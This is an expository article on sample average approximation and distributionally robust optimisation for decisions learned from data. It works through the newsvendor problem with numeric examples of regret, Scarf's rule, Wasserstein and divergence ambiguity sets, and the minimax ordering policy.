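# Sample average approximation and distributionally robust optimisation: regret, guarantees and failures in decisions learned from data

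## What are sample average approximation and distributionally robust optimisation?

Sample average approximation (SAA) and distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) are two methods for making a decision whose cost depends on something uncertain. They apply when the decision maker has past observations of the uncertain quantity but does not know its probability distribution. With SAA, the decision maker treats the past observations as the whole distribution and picks the decision with the lowest average cost over them. With DRO, the decision maker chooses a set of distributions that could plausibly have produced the data, then picks the decision whose expected cost is lowest under the worst distribution in that set.

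Both methods come from operations research and statistics. They are typically used to decide how much stock a shop should order, how much capacity a power company should build, or how an investor should divide a portfolio. Statisticians call SAA empirical risk minimisation, and *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) counts ordinary least-squares regression as an example. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), the usual starting point for DRO is Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, which is about buying stock when demand is unknown.

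### The ideal problem and the oracle

Write x for the decision and ξ (the Greek letter xi) for the uncertain quantity, and let cost(x, ξ) be what decision x costs once ξ is known. If F is the distribution of ξ, the ideal decision minimises the expected cost

E_F[cost(x, ξ)].

Someone who knew F could solve this problem directly. That hypothetical person is the oracle. The real decision maker has only n samples ξ₁, …, ξₙ, which are independent draws from F. SAA puts the empirical distribution, with weight 1/n on each sample, in place of F, so the problem becomes to minimise

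(1/n) · [cost(x, ξ₁) + … + cost(x, ξₙ)].

Bertsimas and colleagues give two reasons for SAA's popularity. Under mild conditions, the SAA decision and its average cost converge to the oracle's decision and cost as n grows, and for many cost functions a computer can solve the SAA problem quickly. They also make two complaints. For a fixed n, SAA seldom comes with a useful guarantee in advance. In some problems, of which portfolio choice is the best documented, a small change in the data can also produce a large change in the decision. These complaints matter most when the samples are historical records. An analyst who simulates samples can always generate more, but a shop with one year of weekly sales has only 52 and can't get more from that year.

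Regret measures the extra cost of making a decision without knowing the true distribution F. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, define it for a policy, which is any rule that turns a data set into a decision. The policy's regret under F is the expected cost of its decision minus the oracle's expected cost. Because the decision depends on random data, expected regret averages over all the data sets that F could have produced. Relative regret divides by the oracle's cost, so it does not change with the unit of measurement. Absolute regret doubles when every demand doubles, so its worst case is unbounded if demand has no upper limit. Worst-case regret is a policy's largest expected regret over all the distributions allowed, and a minimax policy minimises it.

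### Ordering stock from ten past demands

The standard test case is the newsvendor problem. A shop chooses a stock level x before it knows demand D. Each unit short costs b, and each unit left over costs h, so

cost(x, D) = b · max(D − x, 0) + h · max(x − D, 0).

A newsvendor who buys papers at price c and sells them at price p loses p − c on every missed sale and c on every unsold copy, so b = p − c and h = c.

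The oracle's order follows from asking whether one more unit is worth stocking. Let F(x) be the probability that demand is at most x. The extra unit goes unsold with probability F(x), at cost h, and prevents a shortage with probability 1 − F(x), which saves b. Its expected net cost is

h · F(x) − b · (1 − F(x)) = (b + h) · F(x) − b.

This is negative when F(x) is below b/(b + h) and positive when F(x) is above it. So the best order is the smallest x with F(x) ≥ q, where q = b/(b + h) is the critical quantile. If shortages cost three times as much as leftovers, q is 0.75, and the oracle orders enough to meet demand three times out of four.

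A shop that follows SAA does the same with the empirical distribution. That distribution rises by 1/n at each sample, so it first reaches q at the k-th smallest sample, where k = ⌈qn⌉, which is qn rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose the shop has recorded ten demands:

62, 71, 75, 80, 84, 88, 93, 99, 108, 140.

If b = 3 and h = 1, then qn = 7.5, which rounds up to 8, and the eighth smallest demand is 99. An order of 99 leaves a total of 140 units unsold across the seven smaller demands, at a cost of 140, and falls a total of 50 units short across the two larger ones, at a cost of 150. The average cost is 290/10 = 29.0. Each extra unit lowers the average cost by 0.2 between 93 and 99 and raises it by 0.2 between 99 and 108, so an order of 99 minimises the average cost.

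The same numbers illustrate expected regret. Suppose the true distribution gives each of these ten values probability 1/10. The oracle orders 99 and pays 29.0 on average. A shop that does not know this distribution and applies SAA to ten fresh draws orders the eighth smallest. That order is 99 with probability 0.30, 108 with probability 0.25, 93 with probability 0.22, 140 with probability 0.07, and below 93 otherwise. Weighting the extra cost of each order by its probability gives an expected regret of about 3.2, or 11% of the oracle's cost. Nearly half of this regret comes from the 7% of cases in which the shop orders 140.

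### Sets of distributions to guard against

In DRO the decision maker replaces the single distribution F with an ambiguity set 𝒫 and solves

minimise over x the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[cost(x, ξ)].

Kuhn and colleagues offer a psychological and a statistical motive for considering the worst case. The psychological motive is ambiguity aversion: many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when the odds are just as good. Economists have modelled this preference with a theory of choice based on the worst case. This explains why people might like DRO, but it does not show that DRO lowers costs. The statistical motive is that a decision that looks best on one sample tends to look better than it really is, an effect known as the optimizer's curse or overfitting, depending on the field.

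The DRO decision then depends on which distributions the set contains. If it holds only the empirical distribution, DRO is SAA. If it holds every distribution on the possible values, DRO becomes classical robust optimisation, in which the decision maker prepares for the worst outcome. For a shop that orders x and knows only that demand lies between 62 and 140, the worst outcome is either a demand of 62, which costs x − 62, or a demand of 140, which costs 3(140 − x). The two costs are equal at an order of 120.5, where the shop can lose at most 58.5. The average cost of that order on the ten recorded demands would be 38.3, well above 29.0, which is why people complain that robust optimisation is too cautious.

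Between these extremes, researchers have for some time used the same three main families of sets, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still takes them as its standard examples.

A moment set contains all distributions that satisfy a few conditions on averages, most often a given mean and variance. It is easy to describe and often easy to compute with. However, distributions of very different shapes can share the same mean and variance, and the set still contains all of them however much data the decision maker collects.

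A divergence set contains all distributions whose probabilities are close to those of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one. The most common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution P with probabilities pᵢ and an empirical distribution P̂ with probabilities p̂ᵢ, it is

KL(P, P̂) = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / p̂ᵢ).

The radius r is the largest divergence that the set allows. In the example, suppose the weight of the demand 140 doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 and the other nine weights shrink to 0.089 each. The KL divergence of this distribution from the data is only 0.044, but the average cost of ordering 99 rises from 29.0 to 39.4. The chi-squared divergence is used in the same way but averages the squared relative change in each probability, which here is 0.111.

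The KL divergence, KL(P, P̂), is infinite if P gives any weight to a value that P̂ does not. A KL ball around ten recorded demands therefore contains no distribution in which demand can take an unrecorded value such as 150. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) uses this shortcoming to argue for a different distance. The reverse divergence, KL(P̂, P), stays finite when P adds new values, provided P keeps some weight on every observed one. When the possible values are discrete, a ball in the reverse divergence contains exactly the distributions under which the observed data are sufficiently likely.

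A Wasserstein set is based on how far probability has to move. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to two piles of sand: the Wasserstein distance is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. (This is the case p = 1; the general version averages the p-th power of the distance and takes the p-th root.) Take the distribution that gives the unseen value 150 probability 0.1 and each of the ten recorded demands probability 0.09. Its KL divergence from the data is infinite, its reverse divergence is 0.105, and its Wasserstein distance is 6.0 units of demand. If the unseen value is 1,500 instead, the Wasserstein distance rises to 141 while the reverse divergence stays at 0.105, because divergences ignore how far apart the values are. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out, a Wasserstein ball reduces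 to SAA when its radius is zero, and to classical robust optimisation when its radius is as wide as the whole range of possible values.

Using a Wasserstein ball does not change the newsvendor's order. Moving demand by one unit changes the cost by at most 3, so a ball of radius r can raise the expected cost of any order by at most 3r. Distributions in the ball can get arbitrarily close to that limit by moving a tiny probability to very high demand. The worst-case cost is therefore the sample average plus 3r for every order, and the order that minimises it is still 99. Besbes and Mouchtaki mention this equivalence between SAA and Wasserstein DRO. It depends on the shape of the newsvendor cost and on demand having no upper limit, so it does not carry over to decisions in general.

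### Scarf's rule

Scarf asked how much a shop should order if it knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand. His ambiguity set contains every distribution of non-negative demand with that mean and standard deviation. The ten recorded demands have mean 90 and standard deviation 21.0 (dividing by n, not n − 1), which a shop can use as μ and σ in Scarf's rule.

The derivation is short. The shortage max(D − x, 0) equals half of |D − x| + (D − x). The average of |D − x| can never exceed the square root of the average of (D − x)², which is √(σ² + (x − μ)²). This gives the bound on the expected shortage that *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) states for Scarf's problem:

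E[max(D − x, 0)] ≤ ½ · (√(σ² + (x − μ)²) + μ − x).

The expected cost is h(x − μ) plus (b + h) times the expected shortage, so the bound on the shortage turns into a bound on the cost. Setting the derivative of that bound to zero gives Scarf's order:

x = μ + σ · (2q − 1) / (2√(q(1 − q))).

The worst-case cost of this order is σ√(bh). With q = 0.75, the multiplier of σ in the order formula is 0.577, so the order is 90 + 12.1 = 102.1. The worst-case cost is 21.0 × √3 = 36.4. The formula gives an order above the mean when shortages cost more than leftovers, and below it when they cost less.

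The bound holds with equality when |D − x| is constant, that is, when demand takes only two values, equally far above and below the order. For the order of 102.1, the worst distribution gives probability 0.75 to a demand of 77.9 and probability 0.25 to a demand of 126.4. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, set out the full solution, which accounts for demand being non-negative. Under that constraint, the best order is zero if q is below σ²/(μ² + σ²). That threshold is 0.05 in the example, so it does not affect the order.

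The table compares several orders. The last column gives the expected cost if demand follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 90 and standard deviation 21.0. The oracle order would then be 104.2.

| Order | Average cost on the ten demands | Worst-case cost over Scarf's set | Expected cost under the normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (the mean) | 32.0 | 42.1 | 33.6 |
| 99 (SAA) | 29.0 | 36.8 | 27.6 |
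| 102.1 (Scarf) | 29.6 | 36.4 | 26.9 |
| 104.2 (normal oracle) | 30.0 | 36.6 | 26.7 |

Ordering 102.1 instead of 99 raises the shop's average cost on the data by 0.6 and lowers its worst-case cost by 0.3. Both changes are small, but they become large when shortages are very expensive. With b = 99 and h = 1, the critical quantile is 0.99, the SAA order is the largest recorded demand, 140, and Scarf's order is 193.6. The average cost on the ten demands is 50 for SAA and 104 for Scarf, and the worst-case cost is 262 for SAA and 209 for Scarf.

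The two rules also respond differently to extreme values. If demand on the busiest day had been 400 instead of 140, the SAA order (with b = 3 again) would still be 99, because only that day's rank matters. Scarf's order would rise to 171, because both the mean and the standard deviation would increase.

Critics of Scarf's rule object that a two-point distribution is unrealistic, so a shop that uses the rule protects itself against something that will never happen and does worse in likelier cases. Das and colleagues reply that the order matters in practice, not the worst distribution. They show that Scarf's order is also the best order against one fixed distribution with a continuous upper tail, a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, cut off at low values, whose variance is infinite. In the example, the 75% quantile of that t distribution, centred at 90 with scale 14.9, is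 102.1, which matches Scarf's order. According to them, Scarf's orders are close to the best orders for normal and exponential demand at moderate critical quantiles but well above them at high ones. I think their reply answers the objection that the rule is unrealistic, but a shop with ordinary demand and a high critical quantile would still hold a lot of stock.

Later work has mostly kept Scarf's rule and loosened its assumptions. *The distribution free newsboy problem* (1993) gave a very short proof and extended the analysis to a second buying opportunity and to several products. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) proves that the rule still holds in a profit-maximising version where the shop knows only an interval for the mean and an upper limit on the variance. Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025), in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free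 Newsvendor Problem*, extend the rule to risk-averse newsvendors. They find that these newsvendors may do best to order more than others when unsold stock is cheap, and will order less when it is expensive.

Scarf's rule can have positive regret however much data the shop has. Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 90, and the shop has enough data to know the mean and standard deviation exactly. The oracle orders 124.8, which costs 124.8. Scarf's rule orders 142.0, which costs 126.3. More data will not close this gap of 1.5, whereas the regret of SAA goes to zero. *Harmonizing SAA and DRO* (Jin, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the common rule of thumb that SAA does well with plenty of data and moment-based DRO with little. It adds that nobody can easily tell in advance how much data is plenty for a given problem.

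### Three standards of comparison

Studies of SAA and DRO compare decision rules by expected regret, worst-case cost or the reliability of the predicted cost, and which rule is better depends on the measure used.

Expected regret is the difference between a decision's expected cost and the oracle's under the same distribution. Worst-case cost involves no oracle, so a decision can have a high cost and low regret, or the reverse. Scarf's order has its highest expected cost, 36.4, when demand is either 77.9 or 126.4. Every order between those two values has the same expected cost under this distribution, and the oracle can do no better, so the regret is zero. Scarf's set also includes a distribution in which demand is 87.9 with probability 0.99 and 299.3 with probability 0.01. There, Scarf's order has an expected cost of only 20.0, but the oracle orders 87.9 at an expected cost of 6.3, so the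 regret is 13.7. SAA's order of 99 has a regret of 10.7 under the same distribution. Minimising worst-case cost therefore does not guarantee low regret. For the newsvendor, Besbes and Mouchtaki have worked out the worst-case relative regret of SAA exactly for every sample size.

Reliability concerns the predicted cost that comes with a decision. SAA orders 99 and predicts a cost of 29.0, which a manager may well put in the budget. If the true expected cost is higher, this is called out-of-sample disappointment. SAA's prediction tends to be too low because the shop picked the order that looked cheapest on this sample. Averaged over samples, the predicted cost is never above the oracle's true cost. Scarf's prediction of 36.4 is an upper bound on the expected cost for every distribution with mean 90 and standard deviation 21.0, but that mean and standard deviation are estimated from ten observations.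 If the true standard deviation is 25, the expected cost of ordering 102.1 can be as high as 43.4. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, that the predicted cost is at least the true expected cost with a chosen probability, say 95%, over the random draw of the data.

Wasserstein DRO can change reliability without changing regret. A shop that uses a ball of radius 2 orders the same 99 units as one that uses SAA, so it has the same regret under every distribution, but it budgets 35.0 instead of 29.0.

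## How large is SAA's worst-case regret for a given number of samples?

Besbes and Mouchtaki proved a formula for SAA's exact worst-case regret in the newsvendor problem, for every sample size and every critical quantile. For the shop with ten recorded demands and q = 0.75, SAA's expected cost exceeds the oracle's by at most 16.9%, whatever distribution the demands come from. With a year of weekly sales, the limit is just under 8%. These limits apply to the average over possible data sets, so a shop with an unlucky data set can do worse.

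### Why the worst demand distribution has only two values

The newsvendor cost splits into separate contributions from each unit of stock, which makes it possible to search the infinitely many demand distributions for the worst one.

The unit at level z raises the stock from just below z to z. Stocking it changes the expected cost by (b + h) · (F(z) − q), so the oracle stocks it only if F(z) is below q. SAA orders the k-th smallest sample, where k = ⌈qn⌉, so it leaves out this unit exactly when at least k of the n samples are at or below z. The number of such samples is binomial with n trials and success probability p = F(z), so the chance of a mistake at level z depends on the demand distribution only through p.

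Dividing the expected regret from one unit by what the oracle pays for that unit gives two cases:

- If p < q, the oracle stocks the unit and SAA may fail to. The ratio is (q − p) · P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) / ((1 − q) · p).
- If p ≥ q, the oracle leaves the unit out and SAA may stock it. The ratio is (p − q) · P(Binomial(n, p) < k) / (q · (1 − p)).

SAA's total regret and the oracle's total cost are both sums over units, so their ratio can't exceed the largest ratio for any single unit. If demand takes only two values, F(z) is the same at every level between them, so every unit that matters has the same ratio. An adversary can therefore reach the limit exactly by giving the low value the probability that maximises this ratio. The result is the same whether the two values are 0 and 1 or 50 and 500.

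This short argument follows Chen and Ma's *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024). The original proof by Besbes and Mouchtaki is longer but applies to any policy that orders one of the ranked samples or picks among them at random. They needed that generality to find the minimax policy.

Relative regret is largest when demand takes only two values. Besbes and Mouchtaki explain that when demand has a heavy tail, the oracle's cost is also high, so relative regret stays moderate. With two-point demand, the oracle's cost can be low, while the shop has to choose between two extreme orders and pays heavily if it picks the wrong one. A similar argument shows that if demand can't exceed some maximum M, the worst distribution for absolute regret puts all its weight on 0 and M.

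### Twenty samples and a critical quantile of 0.9

Suppose each unit of shortage costs b = 0.9 and each leftover unit costs h = 0.1, so q = 0.9. Demand is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. An order of 1 costs 0.1 · (1 − μ) on average, and an order of 0 costs 0.9 · μ. Ordering 0 therefore costs μ − 0.1 more than ordering 1, so the oracle orders 1 when μ is above 0.1 and 0 when it is below.

With 20 samples, SAA orders the 18th smallest. That sample equals 1 only if at most 17 of the demands are 0, so SAA orders 1 only if at least 3 of the 20 demands equal 1. When μ is above 0.1, SAA makes a mistake if it sees two or fewer high demands, and its relative regret is

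P(Binomial(20, μ) ≤ 2) · (μ − 0.1) / (0.1 · (1 − μ)).

When μ is below 0.1, the mistake is to order 1 after seeing three or more high demands, and the relative regret is

P(Binomial(20, μ) ≥ 3) · (0.1 − μ) / (0.9 · μ).

| Probability of high demand μ | Oracle's order | Chance that SAA orders the other value | Extra cost of that mistake, relative to the oracle's cost | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
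| 0.05 | 0 | 7.5% | 111% | 8.4% |
| 0.12 | 1 | 56.3% | 23% | 12.8% |
| 0.15 | 1 | 40.5% | 59% | 23.8% |
| 0.18 | 1 | 27.5% | 98% | 26.8% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 9.1% | 200% | 18.3% |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1.2% | 385% | 4.7% |

Regret is small near μ = 0.1 because the two orders cost almost the same, even though SAA often picks the wrong one. It is also small when μ is large, because SAA then almost never picks the wrong order. In between, it peaks at 26.8% near μ = 0.18. For μ below 0.1, the peak is only 8.6%. With 20 samples, SAA's worst-case regret is therefore much higher from ordering too little than from ordering too much.

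### Why more data can raise the worst case

SAA rounds qn up to a whole number, so the number of high demands it needs to see before ordering the high value rises in steps. For q = 0.9, this threshold is one with up to 9 samples, two with 10 to 19, and three with 20 to 29. While the threshold stays the same, each new sample is another chance to reach it, so SAA becomes less likely to order too little and more likely to order too much. When the threshold goes up by one, the balance shifts back.

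| Samples | High demands needed before SAA orders the high value | Worst regret from ordering too little | Worst regret from ordering too much | SAA's worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 16.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 49.3% | 9.7% | 49.3% |
| 15 | 2 | 21.4% | 19.9% | 21.4% |
| 16 | 2 | 18.4% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| 19 | 2 | 12.0% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 20 | 3 | 26.8% | 8.6% | 26.8% |
| 29 | 3 | 9.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% |

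The 100% for nine samples occurs when demand is almost always low. If μ is tiny, the oracle orders 0 and has an expected cost of 0.9μ. The shop sees a high demand among its nine samples with probability about 9μ, in which case it orders 1 and pays about 0.1 for the leftover unit. Its expected extra cost is therefore also about 0.9μ, which doubles the total.

SAA's worst-case regret rises from 21.4% with 15 samples to 29.3% with 19. A shop with 19 records that had to use SAA would therefore get a better worst-case guarantee by discarding four of them. Besbes and Mouchtaki point out that this also implies the stronger result that, for some fixed distribution, one more sample raises SAA's expected regret.

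If demand is uniform between 0 and 1 and q = 0.9, an order of x has relative regret (x − 0.9)²/0.09. The k-th smallest of n uniform samples is k/(n + 1) on average. With nine samples, SAA orders the largest, which is 0.9 on average, and its expected relative regret is 9.1%. With ten samples, it orders the second largest, which is 0.82 on average, and its expected relative regret is 21.2%. The tenth sample more than doubles the regret for uniform demand, although it halves the worst-case regret. Which sample sizes suit SAA therefore depends on the demand distribution, which the shop doesn't know.

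### The minimax policy

Besbes and Mouchtaki also found the minimax policy, which has the lowest worst-case regret of any policy. It randomises between two samples of neighbouring rank, except at some small sample sizes, where ordering the smallest or the largest sample is optimal. They choose the probabilities so that the worst regret from ordering too little equals the worst regret from ordering too much. If the two were unequal, shifting probability towards the higher or the lower rank would reduce the larger one.

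With 20 samples and q = 0.9, the policy orders the 18th smallest sample with probability 0.525 and the 19th smallest with probability 0.475. With two-point demand, it orders 0 if at most one sample is high and 1 if three or more are. If exactly two are high, it orders 1 with probability 0.475 and 0 otherwise. The worst-case regret on both sides is 18.9%, compared with 26.8% for SAA.

No other policy can beat 18.9%. To see why, suppose an adversary draws μ at random, picking 0.174 with probability 0.59 and 0.042 with probability 0.41. The shop knows these values and probabilities but not which value was drawn, and its data consist only of the number of high demands. A higher count makes it more likely that μ is 0.174, so the best response is to order 1 when the count is high enough. The adversary chose these probabilities so that the shop is indifferent between the two orders when the count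 is exactly two. The coin-tossing policy is therefore a best response, and its average relative regret is 18.9% because it has that regret at both values of μ. Any other policy averages at least 18.9% against this adversary, so its regret must be at least 18.9% for one of the two values.

Besbes and Mouchtaki show that a shop can order the weighted average of the two ranked samples, here 0.525 times the 18th plus 0.475 times the 19th, instead of choosing between them at random. Because the newsvendor cost is convex, the cost of the averaged order never exceeds the weighted average of the two orders' costs. The averaged order is therefore at least as good as the random one for every distribution, and it has the same worst case.

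The theorem doesn't say which two ranks to use. Besbes and Mouchtaki computed the minimax policy for every sample size up to 200 at q = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each time, one of the two ranks was the SAA rank and the other was next to it, so the policy is a small correction to SAA. The correction helps most where rounding hurts SAA most. At q = 0.9, it cuts the worst-case regret by more than half with nine samples and by a third with 19.

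### How many samples a target requires

SAA's worst-case regret can rise again as samples are added, so a shop that wants regret below some target needs to know the smallest sample size from which it stays below that target. Besbes and Mouchtaki count samples this way. At q = 0.9, SAA's worst-case regret is below 25% with 15 samples but not with 18, so their answer for a 25% target is 21.

| Samples required at q = 0.9 | 25% regret | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
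|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, exact | 21 | 23 | 42 | 71 | 210 |
| Minimax policy, exact | 14 | 19 | 25 | 50 | 161 |
| SAA, from the earlier bound | 5,088 | 7,780 | 13,530 | 29,762 | over 100,000 |

Less extreme critical quantiles require less data. At q = 0.7, SAA needs 31 samples to reach a worst-case regret of 10% and 84 to reach 5%, while the minimax policy needs 21 and 68.

The last row of the table starts from a bound by Levi, Perakis and Uichanco (2015), in *The Data-Driven Newsvendor Problem*. For any demand distribution, the probability that SAA's relative regret exceeds ε is at most

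2 · exp(−n · ε² · min(q, 1 − q) / (18 + 8ε)).

Besbes and Mouchtaki turned this into a bound on expected regret by adding up the probabilities over all values of ε. Chen and Ma object that the sum includes values of ε above 1, which the proof by Levi and colleagues doesn't cover. If they are right, the third row doesn't follow from the bound by Levi and colleagues, but the exact rows are unaffected because they don't depend on it.

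The comparison makes the earlier bound look worse than it is, because Levi and colleagues wanted the regret to be small with high probability, not just on average. Suppose a shop with q = 0.9 wants to be 95% sure that its relative regret is at most 10%. The bound gives about 69,000 samples. If demand is high with a probability just above 0.109, ordering 0 costs slightly over 10% more than the best order, and SAA makes that mistake more than 5% of the time until it has about 3,300 samples, so the shop needs at least that many. The bound may still be as much as 20 times too large, but that is much less than the 400-fold gap in the 10% column. For a shop that only wants low average regret, 71 samples are enough, because most of its mistakes in the worst case add little cost or are rare.

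Levi and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the demand distribution through a measure they call the weighted mean spread. They report that it matches SAA's accuracy in their computational experiments. Uichanco's 2013 thesis, *Data-driven optimization and analytics for operations management applications*, derives a version for log-concave distributions (a class that includes the normal and the exponential). This version doesn't require the shop to know the distribution's parameters.

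Besbes and Mouchtaki also simulated SAA and the minimax policy on four common distributions, again with q = 0.9. They drew 100,000 data sets for each case and measured the cost of each order on 1,000 fresh demands. This table gives the number of samples required for an average relative regret of 10% and 5%:

| Demand distribution | SAA, 10% | Minimax, 10% | SAA, 5% | Minimax, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
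| Uniform | 14 | 13 | 25 | 22 |
| Exponential | 20 | 18 | 40 | 37 |
| Log-normal | 20 | 19 | 40 | 36 |
| Pareto | 20 | 18 | 93 | 93 |
| Worst case (two values) | 71 | 50 | 210 | 161 |

The minimax policy mostly does slightly better than SAA on these four ordinary distributions, even though it is designed for the worst case. One exception is log-normal demand with a target of 15%, where the minimax policy needs 14 samples and SAA needs only 10. Because the advantage is small, a shop that is confident its demand looks like one of the four would gain little by switching from SAA.

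### The limit for large samples

As n grows, the difference between the two policies disappears. Besbes and Mouchtaki prove that both have a worst-case relative regret of C/√n plus terms that shrink faster, with the same constant

C = 0.17 / √(q(1 − q)).

The constant comes from a normal approximation. With n samples, the share of high demands in the data differs from its true probability by about √(q(1 − q)/n) when μ is close to 1 − q. The adversary does best to pick a μ that differs from 1 − q by a similar amount, p times √(q(1 − q)/n), because the shop would notice a much larger difference, and the wrong order would cost almost nothing extra if the difference were much smaller. The chance of a mistake is then about 1 − Φ(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the relative cost of the mistake is about p/√(q(1 − q)n). Their product is largest at p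 ≈ 0.75, where p · (1 − Φ(p)) is 0.17.

The minimax policy has the same constant as SAA because changing the rank by one shifts the threshold by only one high demand out of n, while the number of high demands fluctuates randomly by order √n. One rank matters with 20 samples but is negligible with 20,000. A policy would have a larger constant only if its rank differed from qn by some multiple of √n. SAA therefore has the best possible constant as well as the best rate, so for large n no policy can reduce its worst-case relative regret by any fixed percentage.

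The formula underestimates SAA's worst-case regret at the sample sizes shops usually have. For q = 0.9 the constant is 0.57, so the formula gives a regret of 5.7% at n = 100, but the exact worst case is 8.1%. The formula also implies that about 130 samples are enough for 5% regret, but the minimax policy needs 161 and SAA needs 210. The constant grows as q approaches 0 or 1. At q = 0.99 it is 1.7, three times as large as at q = 0.9, so a shop with very expensive shortages needs about nine times as much data for the same guarantee.

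The 1/√n rate applies to expected cost. *Beyond Expected Profit* (Besbes and Rieger, 2026) shows that the best possible rate slows to n^(−1/4) if the shop also dislikes the variability that comes from setting its order using random data.

### Why regret often shrinks like 1/n

Two-point demand is a bad case for learning because a small error in estimating a probability can make the order jump across the gap between the two values. Most demand distributions have no such gap at the optimal order.

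The regret of an order x is the area between F and the horizontal line at height q, from x to the optimal order x*, multiplied by b + h. The height of this area at x is |F(x) − q|. For SAA it is typically about √(q(1 − q)/n), whatever the distribution. The width is |x − x*|. With two-point demand the width can be the whole gap however much data there are, so the area shrinks only as fast as the height, like 1/√n. If demand has a density f at x*, the width is about |F(x) − q|/f, so it shrinks at the same rate as the height. The area is then roughly a triangle, and the expected regret is about

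(b + h) · q(1 − q) / (2 · f · n).

For the shop with q = 0.75 and normal demand with mean 90 and standard deviation 21, the density at the optimal order is 0.0151 and the expected regret is about 24.8/n. With a year of weekly sales, this is about 0.5, or 2% of the oracle's cost. The limit for an unknown distribution is just under 8%.

Chen and Ma describe what lies between these two cases. They call a distribution clustered, with parameters β, γ and ζ, if every order a within distance ζ of the optimal order a* satisfies

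|a − a*| ≤ (1/γ) · |F(a) − q|^(1/(β+1)).

The condition means that an order whose quantile is close to q can't be far from the optimal order. If β = 0, F rises at least linearly around a*, which is the case when the density there is at least γ. If β = 1, the density may be zero at a*, but F must rise at least quadratically on both sides. If β = ∞, the condition rules nothing out, and gaps are possible.

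Since |F(a) − q| is about 1/√n for SAA, the width is at most about n^(−1/(2β+2)). Multiplying it by the height of n^(−1/2) gives a regret of order

n^(−(β+2)/(2β+2)).

The exponent is 1 for β = 0, 3/4 for β = 1 and 1/2 for β = ∞. Up to constants, 100 samples give a regret of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 respectively. Chen and Ma prove this for both absolute and relative regret, on average and with high probability. For relative regret, they also require that F is not too close to 0 or 1 near a*, because otherwise the oracle's cost could be tiny. The shop doesn't have to know β, γ or ζ, because SAA doesn't use them.

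They also prove that no policy can do better, even one that knows all three parameters. The proof uses two nearly identical distributions, which both put most of their weight on 0 and on a higher value H and spread the rest evenly in between. The first puts probability q on 0, so its best order is 0. The second puts slightly less on 0, by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and its best order is H. With n samples, the data from the two are so similar that any policy makes the same decision under both at least two thirds of the time. No order is closer than H/2 to both 0 and H, so under one of the distributions the policy is at least H/2 away from the best order with probability at least 1/3. The clustering condition limits how large H can be, and a larger β allows a larger H.

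These theorems describe how fast regret shrinks as the number of samples grows, but their constants are loose. When only the mean demand m is known, Chen and Ma bound SAA's expected regret by 2.61 · (b + h) · m / ((1 − q)√n). For the shop with ten samples and a mean demand of 90, this bound is almost 1,200, while the oracle's expected cost is about 27 if demand is normal with standard deviation 21. The exact formula is more useful for small data sets.

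In practice the rate also depends on the number of samples. Any distribution with positive density at the optimal order eventually has a regret of order 1/n, but if the density is high only in a tiny interval, a shop with few samples will often order something outside it. Chen and Ma simulated SAA on uniform, exponential, Pareto, log-normal and two-point demand with up to 200 samples, averaging the absolute regret over 10,000 repetitions. At q = 0.4, exponential demand had a lower regret than Pareto demand for small samples and a higher one for large samples. A condition based only on the lowest density near the optimum can't explain this crossing if the density is lowest at the optimum itself, because the lowest value is then the same however small the neighbourhood is. Chen and Ma's condition can, because the smallest β that fits depends on how far from the optimal order the shop is likely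 to end up. With γ = 1 and a neighbourhood matched to 11 samples, this β is lower for exponential demand (2.3) than for Pareto demand (5.6), but with 196 samples it is slightly higher (0.28 against 0.26).

At q = 0.9, the regrets of the exponential distribution and one of the two-point distributions never cross, although the condition suggests they should. Chen and Ma also say that their condition doesn't explain the ranking of relative regrets, because the oracle's cost depends on the whole distribution, especially its tail.

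### Adding up regret over many periods

A shop usually orders every week and learns from each new demand, so many researchers measure cumulative regret, the total over N periods. Regret of order 1/√n with n samples adds up to a total of order √N, and regret of order 1/n adds up to a total of order log N. The two measures describe the same behaviour with very different rates, so they are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

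Lin, Huh and colleagues (2022) proved in *Data-driven newsvendor problem* that SAA's worst-case regret grows at most as √N in general, and at most as log N if the density of demand is at least some value f₀ within some distance w of the optimal order. Both bounds match lower bounds from earlier work, so no policy's worst-case regret can grow more slowly with N. They also showed that any policy has a worst-case regret of at least order 1/(f₀w), but their upper bound for SAA was larger by a factor of log N, which left a gap in how regret depends on f₀ and w.

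Lyu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems*, closed this gap. They proved that SAA's cumulative regret is of order

log N / f₀ + 1/(f₀w),

and that no policy can do better, up to constants. The width w is only in the second term, which doesn't grow with N. If the interval with enough density is half as wide, the shop loses more in its early periods, but its long-run regret grows as before.

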